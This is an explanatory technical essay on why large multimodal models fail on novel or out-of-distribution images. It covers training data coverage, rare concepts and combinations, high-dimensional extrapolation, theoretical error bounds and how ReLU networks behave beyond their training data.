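# Why novel inputs defeat large multimodal models, and how far an opponent can exploit it

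## How a multimodal model learns, and what makes an input novel

A large multimodal model is an artificial neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, here mainly images and text, and produces text. People use these models to read charts and scanned documents, answer questions about photographs, and operate software from pictures of the screen. The models learn what a dog looks like from examples. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the network's output fits a very large collection of them. People also give the models pictures and questions that don't closely resemble any of these examples. The models handle many of these well, but on others they make mistakes that a small child would not, and someone who knows which inputs cause these mistakes can provoke them deliberately.

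### From picture to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks how many legs the dog has. A typical model has three components for the job: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement compactly. The encoder E turns the image x into a list of vectors (a vector is an ordered list of numbers), V = E(x). The connector P converts each of them into the kind of vector the language model works with, Z = P(V). The language model f takes those vectors, followed by the vectors for the words of the question q, as one sequence, and assigns a probability to each possible answer a:

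p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

Here emb(q) stands for the question's vectors, and the semicolon for placing one list after the other.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model whose encoder cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A photograph of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, about the largest the encoder supports, gives 96 × 96 = 9,216 squares, and the encoder computes 1,024 numbers for each. The model then merges every block of 3 × 3 neighbouring squares, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, and the connector turns each position into a vector of 5,120 numbers. A dog's leg 40 pixels wide is then roughly one position wide. The language model receives the photograph only as these vectors, so any detail missing from them is lost.

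A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers combine the image vectors with the question's vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of steps:

p(a | x, q) = p(a₁ | x, q) × p(a₂ | x, q, a₁) × …

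For the dog, the answer may be the single token "four". Models that reason at length before answering generate that reasoning with the same loop.

Lee and colleagues traced a picture of a dog on grass through one such system. They had joined an existing vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own, and trained only the connector between them. At each layer, they measured which word the image positions were closest to. When the measurement accounted for how the remaining layers transform the activations, it found "dog" at the dog's positions from layer 12 of 78. A simpler version found it only from the middle layers. A linear classifier could already separate object from background almost perfectly in the connector's output. The encoder and connector therefore supply "dog" before the language model has done much processing, but these results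 don't show whether they also supply the number of legs.

Designs differ in detail. The variant in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) uses a single layer instead of a vision encoder to map pieces of the image into the language model's space. The network in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), from the Youtu Foundation Model Team, reserves some components for image positions and others for text, though both kinds of vector are still in one sequence.

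### What each part learns from

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual order of training: the encoder, then the connector, then all components together on instructions, and finally reinforcement learning.

The encoder learns from pictures with captions. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) used 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. The main exercise is matching images to texts. Each training step takes about 32,000 image-text pairs, combines every image with every text to make roughly a billion combinations, and adjusts the encoder so that true pairs score high and false ones low. An encoder can do well at this by telling a dog from a cat, or a lawn from a sofa. Captions seldom mention that a dog has four legs, so matching alone probably rewards leg-counting very little. Developers know that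 encoders trained this way are weak on fine detail, and they add other exercises to correct it. DeepSeek-AI first trained its encoder by matching about 47 billion pairs at low resolution, then trained it further on charts, printed text and captions at high resolution.

The language model learns by next-token prediction, in which it is trained to put high probability on the token that comes next, given the text so far. Many developers finish the language model first and attach vision later. For the model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) first trained only the connector on 67 billion tokens, then trained all three components on about two trillion more. DeepSeek-AI included pictures from the start, in a collection of 45 trillion tokens with a 7:1 ratio of text to multimodal material.

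Text is a poor substitute for pictures. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) estimates that a token of plain text contributes 0.013 times as much as a caption token to a model's ability to predict image captions, so about 77 text tokens equal one caption token. The figure is only an indication, because the main experiments used a small model of 300 million parameters and better caption prediction did not reliably raise scores on vision tests. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a model learns what dogs look like by processing a million sentences about them.

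Instruction training then shows the model example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

For most of this training, the target is text. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that connector training and instruction training share one objective, to maximise the probability of the correct words. The picture affects training only as far as it helps to predict those words. If "four" is the right answer in nearly every example about a dog's legs, a network that outputs "four" whenever it recognises a dog does as well in training as one that counts. The Qwen Team ran into this problem and added counting tasks with counter-intuitive answers to the reinforcement stage, so that the model would unlearn what the team calls "flawed knowledge priors".

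### Inside and outside the training distribution

Statisticians treat a model's training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Images of dogs on lawns are probable under it, and images of dogs in spacesuits are much less so. A novel input, technically called an out-of-distribution input, is one that is very improbable under the training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use.

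*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of shift. In covariate shift, the images change while the correct labels stay the same, as when a model trained on daylight photographs of dogs receives thermal ones. In semantic shift, the categories themselves are new. Both definitions date from when training sets had a fixed list of categories, and the boundary is much harder to draw for data gathered from the whole web.

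A model extrapolates when it has no training data near an input. The formula above gives every answer a probability whatever the pixels are, even if they are pure static, and it does not indicate when the result is an extrapolation.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs shift or when an opponent chooses them. A claim of robustness needs to specify the kind of change and its size. Lee and colleagues tested a model they had built on GLM-5.3 with altered images from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. Moderate noise and moderate changes in brightness or colour saturation did not clearly lower the model's score. Severe noise lowered it by 21 percentage points, and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17.

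### Four kinds of novelty

A dog can be novel to a model in several ways, and they have less in common than the shared name suggests.

The dog in a photograph may belong to a rare breed. The Azawakh, a lean West African sighthound, appears in few captions, so a model may well call it a greyhound. It is part of the long tail, the many things that each occur rarely but together make up much of the world. The Qwen Team observes that most real-world entities are rare in its data, and it samples the prominent ones more heavily so that the model gets a clear signal about them. The photograph itself is ordinary, but the model lacks a piece of knowledge that more examples or a web search would supply.

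A five-legged dog is a different problem, because the model knows a lot about dogs and that knowledge misleads it. Dogs, legs and lawns are all common, and only the combination is improbable. Researchers call such a picture a counterfactual image, meaning one that shows a familiar subject with one detail changed against expectation. They call what the model has learned to treat as normal for the subject a prior. When *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on animals with an extra leg, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

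An input can also be novel because the task is new, even if the image is ordinary. Suppose a model is shown a row of six dogs and given an invented rule: start from one, double the total for each dog that faces left, and subtract one for each that faces right. The image may be typical of the training distribution, but the relation between the image and the right answer has no precedent, so more photographs of dogs would not help. The model has to take the rule from the question, or discover it by trial, and then carry it out.

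Finally, an input may be adversarial, meaning that somebody chose or constructed it to make a model fail. One example is a dog photograph with pixel values altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but the model answers "cat". A picture of a rare breed or a five-legged dog can also be adversarial, if somebody searched for an input that would make the model fail and found that this one did. An opponent who finds a picture that would appear by accident once in a billion uploads can send it as often as they like.

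### Why a high average says little

A test score is an average over the test's items, so each kind of input affects it in proportion to how often it appears. Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) found in *CounterCount* that 16 models averaged 91.6% when counting parts of normal subjects and 49.5% when the number of one part had been changed, while people stayed above 97% on both. If one in every hundred pictures in an otherwise normal test were changed this way, the models' average would fall from 91.6% to 91.2%, a drop hardly anyone would notice.

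A model's benchmark score may not measure how well it interprets images. Lee and colleagues gave their GLM-5.2 system the questions from MMMU, a widely used college-level test, with the pictures removed. It still scored 63.6%, against 71.4% with the pictures and 26.4% for random guessing. The pictures added 20 points in accounting, where the numbers were in the image, but didn't help in art, because those questions could be answered from general knowledge.

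A model's high score on one visual test can be a poor guide to its scores on others. The announcement *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3% on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with figures, but 58.5% on the company's own test of basic visual perception. On ZeroBench, a set of deliberately difficult visual questions, it solved 23% even with five attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar spread of scores. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the gaps between these scores don't measure novelty.

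Average accuracy is nearly useless for judging how well a model withstands an opponent. It measures how often the model is right on inputs drawn from some distribution, but an opponent who can alter each photograph within certain limits needs to find only one version of it that the model gets wrong. A model can therefore answer correctly on 99% of ordinary photographs and on none of them once the opponent has altered them.

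### Pattern prediction and general reasoning

Critics often respond to these failures by calling the models mere pattern matchers, and defenders reply that the models reason. The dispute is hard to settle until each side says how accurate it expects the models to be on unfamiliar inputs, which can be tested.

Pattern prediction means answering by resemblance to training examples, so accuracy falls as resemblance falls. General reasoning means working out and applying a rule that holds whether or not the case resembles training examples. With general reasoning, accuracy should stay the same when only familiarity changes and everything else, including the number of steps, is held constant. For example, a system that counts legs should do equally well on dogs with three, four and five of them. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes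 statistical regularities from genuine algorithmic learning, and looks for the difference by examining what happens as inputs leave the training distribution.

Measurements on text tend to fall between what pure pattern prediction would produce, a steep loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and what pure rule-following would produce, no loss at all. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real documents with tasks of identical structure about invented ones, and accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions. The wrong answers rarely repeated the real-world fact, so simple recall does not explain the loss. *RepoReasoner* (2026) rewrote programming problems to keep the logic but make the inputs and outputs unfamiliar. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 58.8% for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 69.1% to 65.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes this to dependence on shortcuts from training data. That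 seems too harsh, since the two models kept about 88% and 94% of their original accuracy, far more than pure pattern prediction would suggest. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the drops may differ in size for current ones.

The same model can work out some answers and recall others, sometimes within a single response. It may correctly apply an invented rule about left-facing dogs, then answer "four" without counting when asked about the legs. It is useful to know which it does on a given input, but accuracy alone cannot always show this. A model with a sound counting procedure will still answer "four" if the fifth leg is missing from the 1,024 vectors that represent the image.

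## How much of the world training data can cover

If accuracy falls as inputs resemble the training examples less, collecting more examples should help. Coverage is the share of the inputs a model will receive that closely resemble something in its training data. Developers have raised it greatly by gathering billions of captioned images. They can't raise it to 100%, because most things in the world are rare, there are far more combinations of things than there are pictures, and images vary in so many ways at once that no collection comes close to covering all the variations.

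### Rare things

Most measurements of rarity use CLIP, which many multimodal models have used as their vision encoder. Like SigLIP 2, CLIP learns by matching images to captions. To classify a picture with it, researchers turn each category name into a caption, such as "a photo of an Azawakh", and pick the caption that best matches the picture. They call this zero-shot classification because nobody trains the encoder on the test's categories. One open version of CLIP learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so outsiders can count what was in its training data.

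In 2024, researchers did this kind of counting for 34 multimodal models and five public training collections. They counted a pair as an example of a concept only if the concept's name appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the picture. More than two-thirds of the concepts turned out to be almost absent relative to the size of the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same things (the correlations between their concept counts ran from 0.63 to 0.97), so pooling them would not fill many gaps. When the researchers plotted accuracy against these counts, they found a log-linear trend:

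accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points, b. Suppose b is 10 and a model recognises a dog breed 40% of the time after 100 training pictures. It would then reach 50% with 1,000 pictures, 60% with 10,000 and 80% with a million. The step from 40% to 50% takes 900 new pictures, and the step from 80% to 90% takes nine million. (The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.)

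The same arithmetic shows why enlarging a whole collection is an inefficient way to improve performance on rare concepts. Going from LAION's 400 million pairs to the 10 billion images behind SigLIP 2 is a 25-fold increase. If the mix stayed the same, every concept would have 25 times as many examples and would gain about 14 points, so the breed would rise from 40% to 54%. Adding just 900 photographs of that breed would achieve 10 of those points. But a developer can do this only after learning which concepts are missing, and until then the only remedy is to enlarge the whole collection.

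Models might score well on common concepts only because the test pictures look like training pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the training samples most similar to the test sets. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts. The researchers then built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The larger models seemed to be closing the gap, though. Among them, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

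Later tests mostly agree. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found a roughly linear relation between the logarithm of frequency and success at matching pictures to captions, which flattened for the best models as they approached a perfect score. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) repeated the ImageNet comparison with finer groups of 40 categories each. Some groups did not fit the trend, including common categories with low accuracy, so rarity is not the only thing that makes a category hard. The same paper tested a sampling method that presented rare concepts more often. It beat an established method on those concepts with half as many training samples and lost almost nothing on common ones, which supports the case for targeted collection.

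The evidence from question-answering models is weaker. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports lower accuracy on emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness. But the name frequencies came from a corpus of books rather than the models' training data, and contempt may be harder to see on a face than joy. For the leading models of late 2026, nobody outside the companies that built them can count the training examples, so b is unknown.

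### Combinations of common things

A five-legged dog is a rare combination of common things, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each element added. A modest vocabulary of 1,000 objects, 100 attributes and 100 settings gives 1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10 million combinations of one object with one attribute in one setting, and a web-scale collection could include most of them. For pictures with two objects, each with its own attribute, the count is about (100,000² ÷ 2) × 100 = 500 billion. Even if no two images showed the same combination, ten billion images would cover only 2% of these.

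Real collections cover far less, because people photograph the same combinations again and again. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulates which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and finds most of the table empty. Plausible pairs that rarely or never appear include "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

So a model that works well on ordinary photographs must already handle many combinations that were absent from its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in CLIP, using photographs from two standard captioned sets whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. CLIP matched captions to these photographs about as well as it did for familiar combinations, and was slightly worse at matching photographs to captions. Its success depended on how common each object was on its own, which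 the researchers summarised with a geometric mean. If one object has a million training examples and the other has 100, the mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, so a single rare object greatly lowers the mean for the pair.

This result suggests that developers need enough examples of each object but not of each pair, which would make coverage easier. The result may be somewhat overstated, because the method counts an object only if it appears in both the picture and its caption, and captions often leave out background objects. Some of the "new" combinations had probably appeared in training pictures whose captions mentioned only one of the objects.

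A different test found a clear cost. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, took the 21,718 most frequent words in LAION's captions, which form about 236 million possible pairs. They measured how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that both words occur in a caption, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities that each word occurs. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Because the formula divides by the separate frequencies, it distinguishes how rare the pairing is from how rare each word is.

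Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object, and had CLIP identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative loss of 30%. A much larger encoder narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Accuracy also fell by up to 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted a small image of an unlikely object into real photographs, which suggests that poor image generation doesn't fully explain the effect. LLaVA, a multimodal model built on CLIP, also answered questions about likely pairings more accurately, and it was more likely to answer "yes" when a question named things that often go together, whatever the picture showed.

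The two results are less contradictory than they look because the second test is harder. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a match as correct if the right photograph was among the model's top ten, and the model could use both objects in the caption to find it. In Qu and Xie's test, the model had to name one object while the other competed with it. Unusual pairings seem to reduce CLIP's accuracy by roughly a third in this harder test, which is a real weakness but far from complete failure.

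Uselis and colleagues tested how well networks handle new combinations of properties, using networks they trained from scratch on simple pictures, such as coloured digits. In one setting, each property had three possible values, and the training set included two of the three combinations for every value. The networks were almost perfect on combinations from training, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on the missing ones. In an even sparser setting, training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped. Adding new combinations did help, and once training included more than three-quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the remaining ones passed 90% on most of the datasets.

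Nobody can collect three-quarters of the world's combinations, but the researchers also found what changes inside the network when it succeeds. Its vector for a picture becomes close to a sum, with one part for each property:

v(red square) = v(red) + v(square)

A network with this structure can derive the representation of a combination missing from its training data. For instance, v(blue square) = v(blue circle) + v(red square) − v(red circle). Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to cover all the others if the sum holds exactly and the parts are sufficiently independent. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 combinations would then cover all 10,000. CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, only partly have this structure. With two combinations per value, the best of the pretrained encoders classified some properties, such as colour,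 with more than 90% accuracy, but did much worse on others.

Combining operations may be harder than combining objects. In tests of small networks, *On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning* found that some designs handled new arrangements of familiar tasks, but every design failed when the tasks required a longer chain of dependent steps than in training.

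### Too many dimensions to fill

Counting combinations of words understates the problem, because images also vary continuously. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. To cover such a space, a training set would need enough examples that every new image has a training image nearby.

In one dimension, a network can approximate a smooth curve with straight segments of length h. Between the ends of a segment, the curve bends away from it by an amount proportional to h². Keeping the error below e requires segments no longer than about √e, so a curve over an interval of length one needs about 1/√e = e^(-1/2) of them. For an error of 0.01, that is about ten segments.

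A smooth surface over two dimensions needs about ten pieces in each direction, or 100 flat pieces in total. In d dimensions the number is of the order of

(e^(-1/2))^d = e^(-d/2)

For an error of 0.01, the number of pieces is 10^d. If each piece needs at least one example to fix its position, ten dimensions require at least ten billion images, and 20 dimensions require ten billion times as many. Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, so the relevant d is far below the full 150,528 dimensions. But even photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, distance, viewpoint, light and background, and most of these take several numbers each to describe.

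This is a worst-case count, for functions that may bend in any direction and about which nothing else is known. Structure can greatly reduce it. Suppose a function of 100 variables is a sum of 100 separate curves. To keep the total error below 0.01, each curve needs an error below 0.0001, which takes 100 segments, so 10,000 segments are enough where the general case would need 10^100. The additive vectors that Uselis and colleagues found are valuable for the same reason. A network that has found the right structure doesn't need examples everywhere, but if it has found the wrong one, its output far from the data can be wrong however well it fits the examples.

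Another common way to describe coverage uses the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training points and has no dents or holes. For images, the hull consists of every picture one could make by blending training images pixel by pixel, with weights that add up to one. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new inputs almost never fall inside this region in high dimensions. This contradicts the common assumption that networks do well because new inputs fall inside the hull.

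The argument starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is around 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object is close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius, so almost any new point lies farther out than the others in some direction.

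Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. As they included more pixels, the share of test images inside the training set's hull shrank exponentially. The share also shrank as they included more of a trained network's internal features. With 10 of a network's 512 features, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

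Balestriero and colleagues call everything outside the convex hull of the training data extrapolation. That is much broader than having no training data nearby, so the term is useless for predicting failure. A normal photograph of a spaniel and a picture of a five-legged dog both lie outside the hull, yet the models handle the spaniel well. How far outside an image lies, and in which direction, must matter more. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie outside the hull even in a space of 64 features, but not arbitrarily far outside, and describes the extent of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited".

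### What the theorems promise

If a developer can't cover every input, it would help to know how much worse a model might do on inputs from a different distribution. The classic answer is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes. The classifier learns from a source distribution S, and people then use it on a target distribution T:

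ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on source and target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of the same type could achieve. The divergence d(S, T) comes from comparing pairs of classifiers of that type. For each pair, one takes the rate at which they disagree on source inputs and the rate at which they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two rates. (The full theorem has one more term, for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.)

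To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target inputs is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms together gives the bound.

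The dog example shows what the divergence term is for. Suppose every source picture shows a dog with four legs, every target picture shows a dog with five, and the task is to say whether the dog has four legs. One available classifier always answers yes, and another counts the legs. Both are perfect on the source pictures, and λ is zero because the counting classifier is also right on every target picture. But the two classifiers agree on every source picture and disagree on every target picture, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows a target error of 100%. This is exactly right for the classifier that always answers yes, but far too pessimistic for the counting classifier, whose true error is zero. The bound is the same for both because accuracy on four-legged dogs cannot distinguish them.

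Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derived a bound for models that take images and text and give free-form answers. In place of an error rate they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their "effective mutual information", EMI, is the mutual information between the input and the model's answer, minus the mutual information between the input and the correct answer. For a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, the simpler version of the bound is

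EMI(P) − EMI(Q) ≤ H × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text measure how far the images and the texts have shifted, and both are zero if nothing has changed. H depends on how uncertain the correct answer and the model's answer can be for a single input. Δ measures how far the model's overall mix of answers departs from the correct mix, on P and Q together. This version assumes that the relations between image, text and correct answer stay the same. A longer version adds terms for changes in those relations.

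Oh and colleagues tested the simpler version of the bound on four LLaVA models with 61 shifts, including blurred images, misspelt questions, harder photographs and questions in other languages. The loss of EMI correlated with the bound at 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones, so the bound is a fair guide to which shifts will reduce EMI most. It is loose, partly because its last term shrinks slowly as Δ falls. Even if Δ is only 0.0001, the term is still 8 × 0.1 = 0.8.

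Both bounds set a ceiling on a model's loss on new inputs, but neither guarantees that the model will do well, because the ceiling is often too high to be informative. Large networks can tell almost any two collections of images apart, which pushes Ben-David and colleagues' divergence towards its maximum, and nobody can calculate λ without correct answers for the target inputs. A high ceiling doesn't mean the model will fail, as the counting classifier shows. Both bounds concern averages over a distribution, so they guarantee nothing about a particular picture, especially one that an opponent picked.

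The newer bound has a further gap, because mutual information does not measure whether answers are right. Suppose a model gets every yes-or-no question right on P and every one wrong on Q. Its answers on Q still depend on the input as strongly as the correct ones do, so it loses no EMI. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only relevance, and that they did not test complex shifts that arise from spurious correlations. Always answering "four" when asked how many legs a dog has is an error caused by such a correlation.

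### Diverse data or familiar tests

Theory doesn't settle how much of the world training data can cover, so much of the argument is over experiments. CLIP recognises objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions better than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of the same objects. Many people took this as evidence that web-scale data makes a model robust. A sceptic can reply that the web is full of sketches and paintings, so these kinds of image may not have been new to CLIP.

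Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP classifies test drawings more accurately when its training data contains similar images (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). Of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test, 3.1% had close duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. The researchers also scored each drawing's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data, up to a maximum of 1. CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when the nearest neighbour scored only 0.38, and up to 69% when it was nearly a copy.

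The researchers then deleted every LAION image that resembled a test image more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, and trained CLIP again on the rest. If near-copies explained CLIP's success, its accuracy should have fallen to around the level of networks trained on ImageNet. It dropped on some tests but stayed high overall.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a different result from a more drastic removal. Researchers selected about 57 million natural photographs from LAION and trained CLIP on those alone. They compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample, in which roughly 8% to 14% of the images were renditions. The model trained only on photographs performed much worse on renditions at every scale they tried.

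These experiments are consistent once we consider what each left in the training data. Deleting the closest matches to a test drawing leaves plenty of other drawings, from which CLIP can learn what drawings of dogs tend to look like, whereas deleting every rendition removes the whole style. So CLIP needs examples of the same kind of picture, but not the particular picture or one very like it. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports this reading, finding that CLIP needs a variety of styles in training to handle new styles and new pairings of style and object.

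The robustness of models trained on web-scale data therefore comes mostly from the diversity of that data, which helps largely by making the tests less novel. A model's good results on sketches are weak evidence that it can handle a kind of image the web lacks, such as the output of a new medical scanner.

### Novelty when the training data is secret

All these experiments depend on public training data, but the developers of the leading models keep theirs secret. For OODBench, Lin and colleagues tried to identify novel inputs without access to the training data. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it is marginal to the scene, like a cup at the edge of a street photograph, or if its unusual form hides the features by which a model would normally recognise it.

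To find such cases automatically, they used the matching scores of two encoders, CLIP and BLIP-2. In theory, an encoder that has learned its matching task perfectly gives image x and label c the score

f(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. This is the same PMI that Qu and Xie used, now between a label and a picture. A low score for an object that really is in the picture suggests that such pictures and such labels seldom went together in training. Lin and colleagues flagged a correct label if its score fell below a threshold, or if a wrong label scored higher. Cases that one encoder flagged became the simpler set, and cases that both flagged became the hard set. People then checked samples by hand. The photographs came from existing collections of everyday scenes and street traffic.

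The final benchmark has about 40,000 image-label pairs. For each pair, the model answers two questions, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so guessing gets 50%. The percentages below are accuracies reported by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | One encoder flagged | Both encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
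| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The objects are common ones, such as people and vehicles, so a shortage of examples of each category doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy fell further on harder questions. When GPT-4o had to count the objects, its accuracy was 48% on ordinary pairs and 36% on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's on ordinary pairs from 92% to 78%. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

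It is less clear that the benchmark measures novelty. Lin and colleagues found negligible overlap between their data and the training collections of open models, but a picture that is absent from a collection can still be of a very familiar kind. A small, half-hidden cup is hard to see even if the training data contains many like it. The selection also favours cases where CLIP fails, and some of the tested models use CLIP as their encoder, so part of their drop in accuracy follows from how the test was built. That can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy changed by about two points or less when Lin and colleagues used other encoders for scoring. A developer with access to the training data could separate difficulty from novelty by counting how often the flagged objects appeared there in similar positions and sizes.

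## What a neural network computes where it has no data

A neural network gives an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and no training set is large enough to eliminate such inputs. Training controls these answers only indirectly, because it adjusts the network's parameters to fit the examples. The most detailed research on this behavior covers networks far smaller than a multimodal model, and the results look contradictory at first. As inputs move further from the training data, some networks' outputs continue in a straight line indefinitely, some networks grow more confident, and others drift back to an average answer.

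### One linear map per region

A simple network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum t through a fixed function. The function that theorists have studied most is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

A unit is on when t is positive, and it then passes t along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so all its layers together amount to one linear map:

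f(x) = Wx + b

When the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, W and b usually change. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear map in each.

A finite number of units has a finite number of on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions, and the outermost ones extend without end. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the path can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stop switching between them. Beyond that point, the output changes at a constant rate along the path.

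*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) examines a network fitted to x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Inside the interval, the network's output is a chain of short straight pieces that stays close to the curve. With 12 units, the chain can have at most 12 bends. Training on 150 points instead of 5 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better.

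Outside the interval there is nothing to fit, and the network extends its last piece. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the last piece is roughly the line 6x − 9. At x = 10 the line gives 51, but the true value is 100. The gap is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

which is 49 at x = 10 and 9,409 at x = 100. More examples from inside the interval would make the edge slope more accurate, but the line would still be a line.

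Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues fitted a GELU network with 64 units to the same curve. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000, because its output grew in a nearly straight line on both sides of the training data. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

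### When the straight line is right

The argument from finitely many regions shows only that a ReLU network becomes linear eventually, which could be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how fast it happens. Take a direction v from the origin, go a distance t along it, and then take a further step h. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βh

where β is a constant slope for that direction. The difference between the network's actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so at ten times the distance the limit on that difference is a tenth as large.

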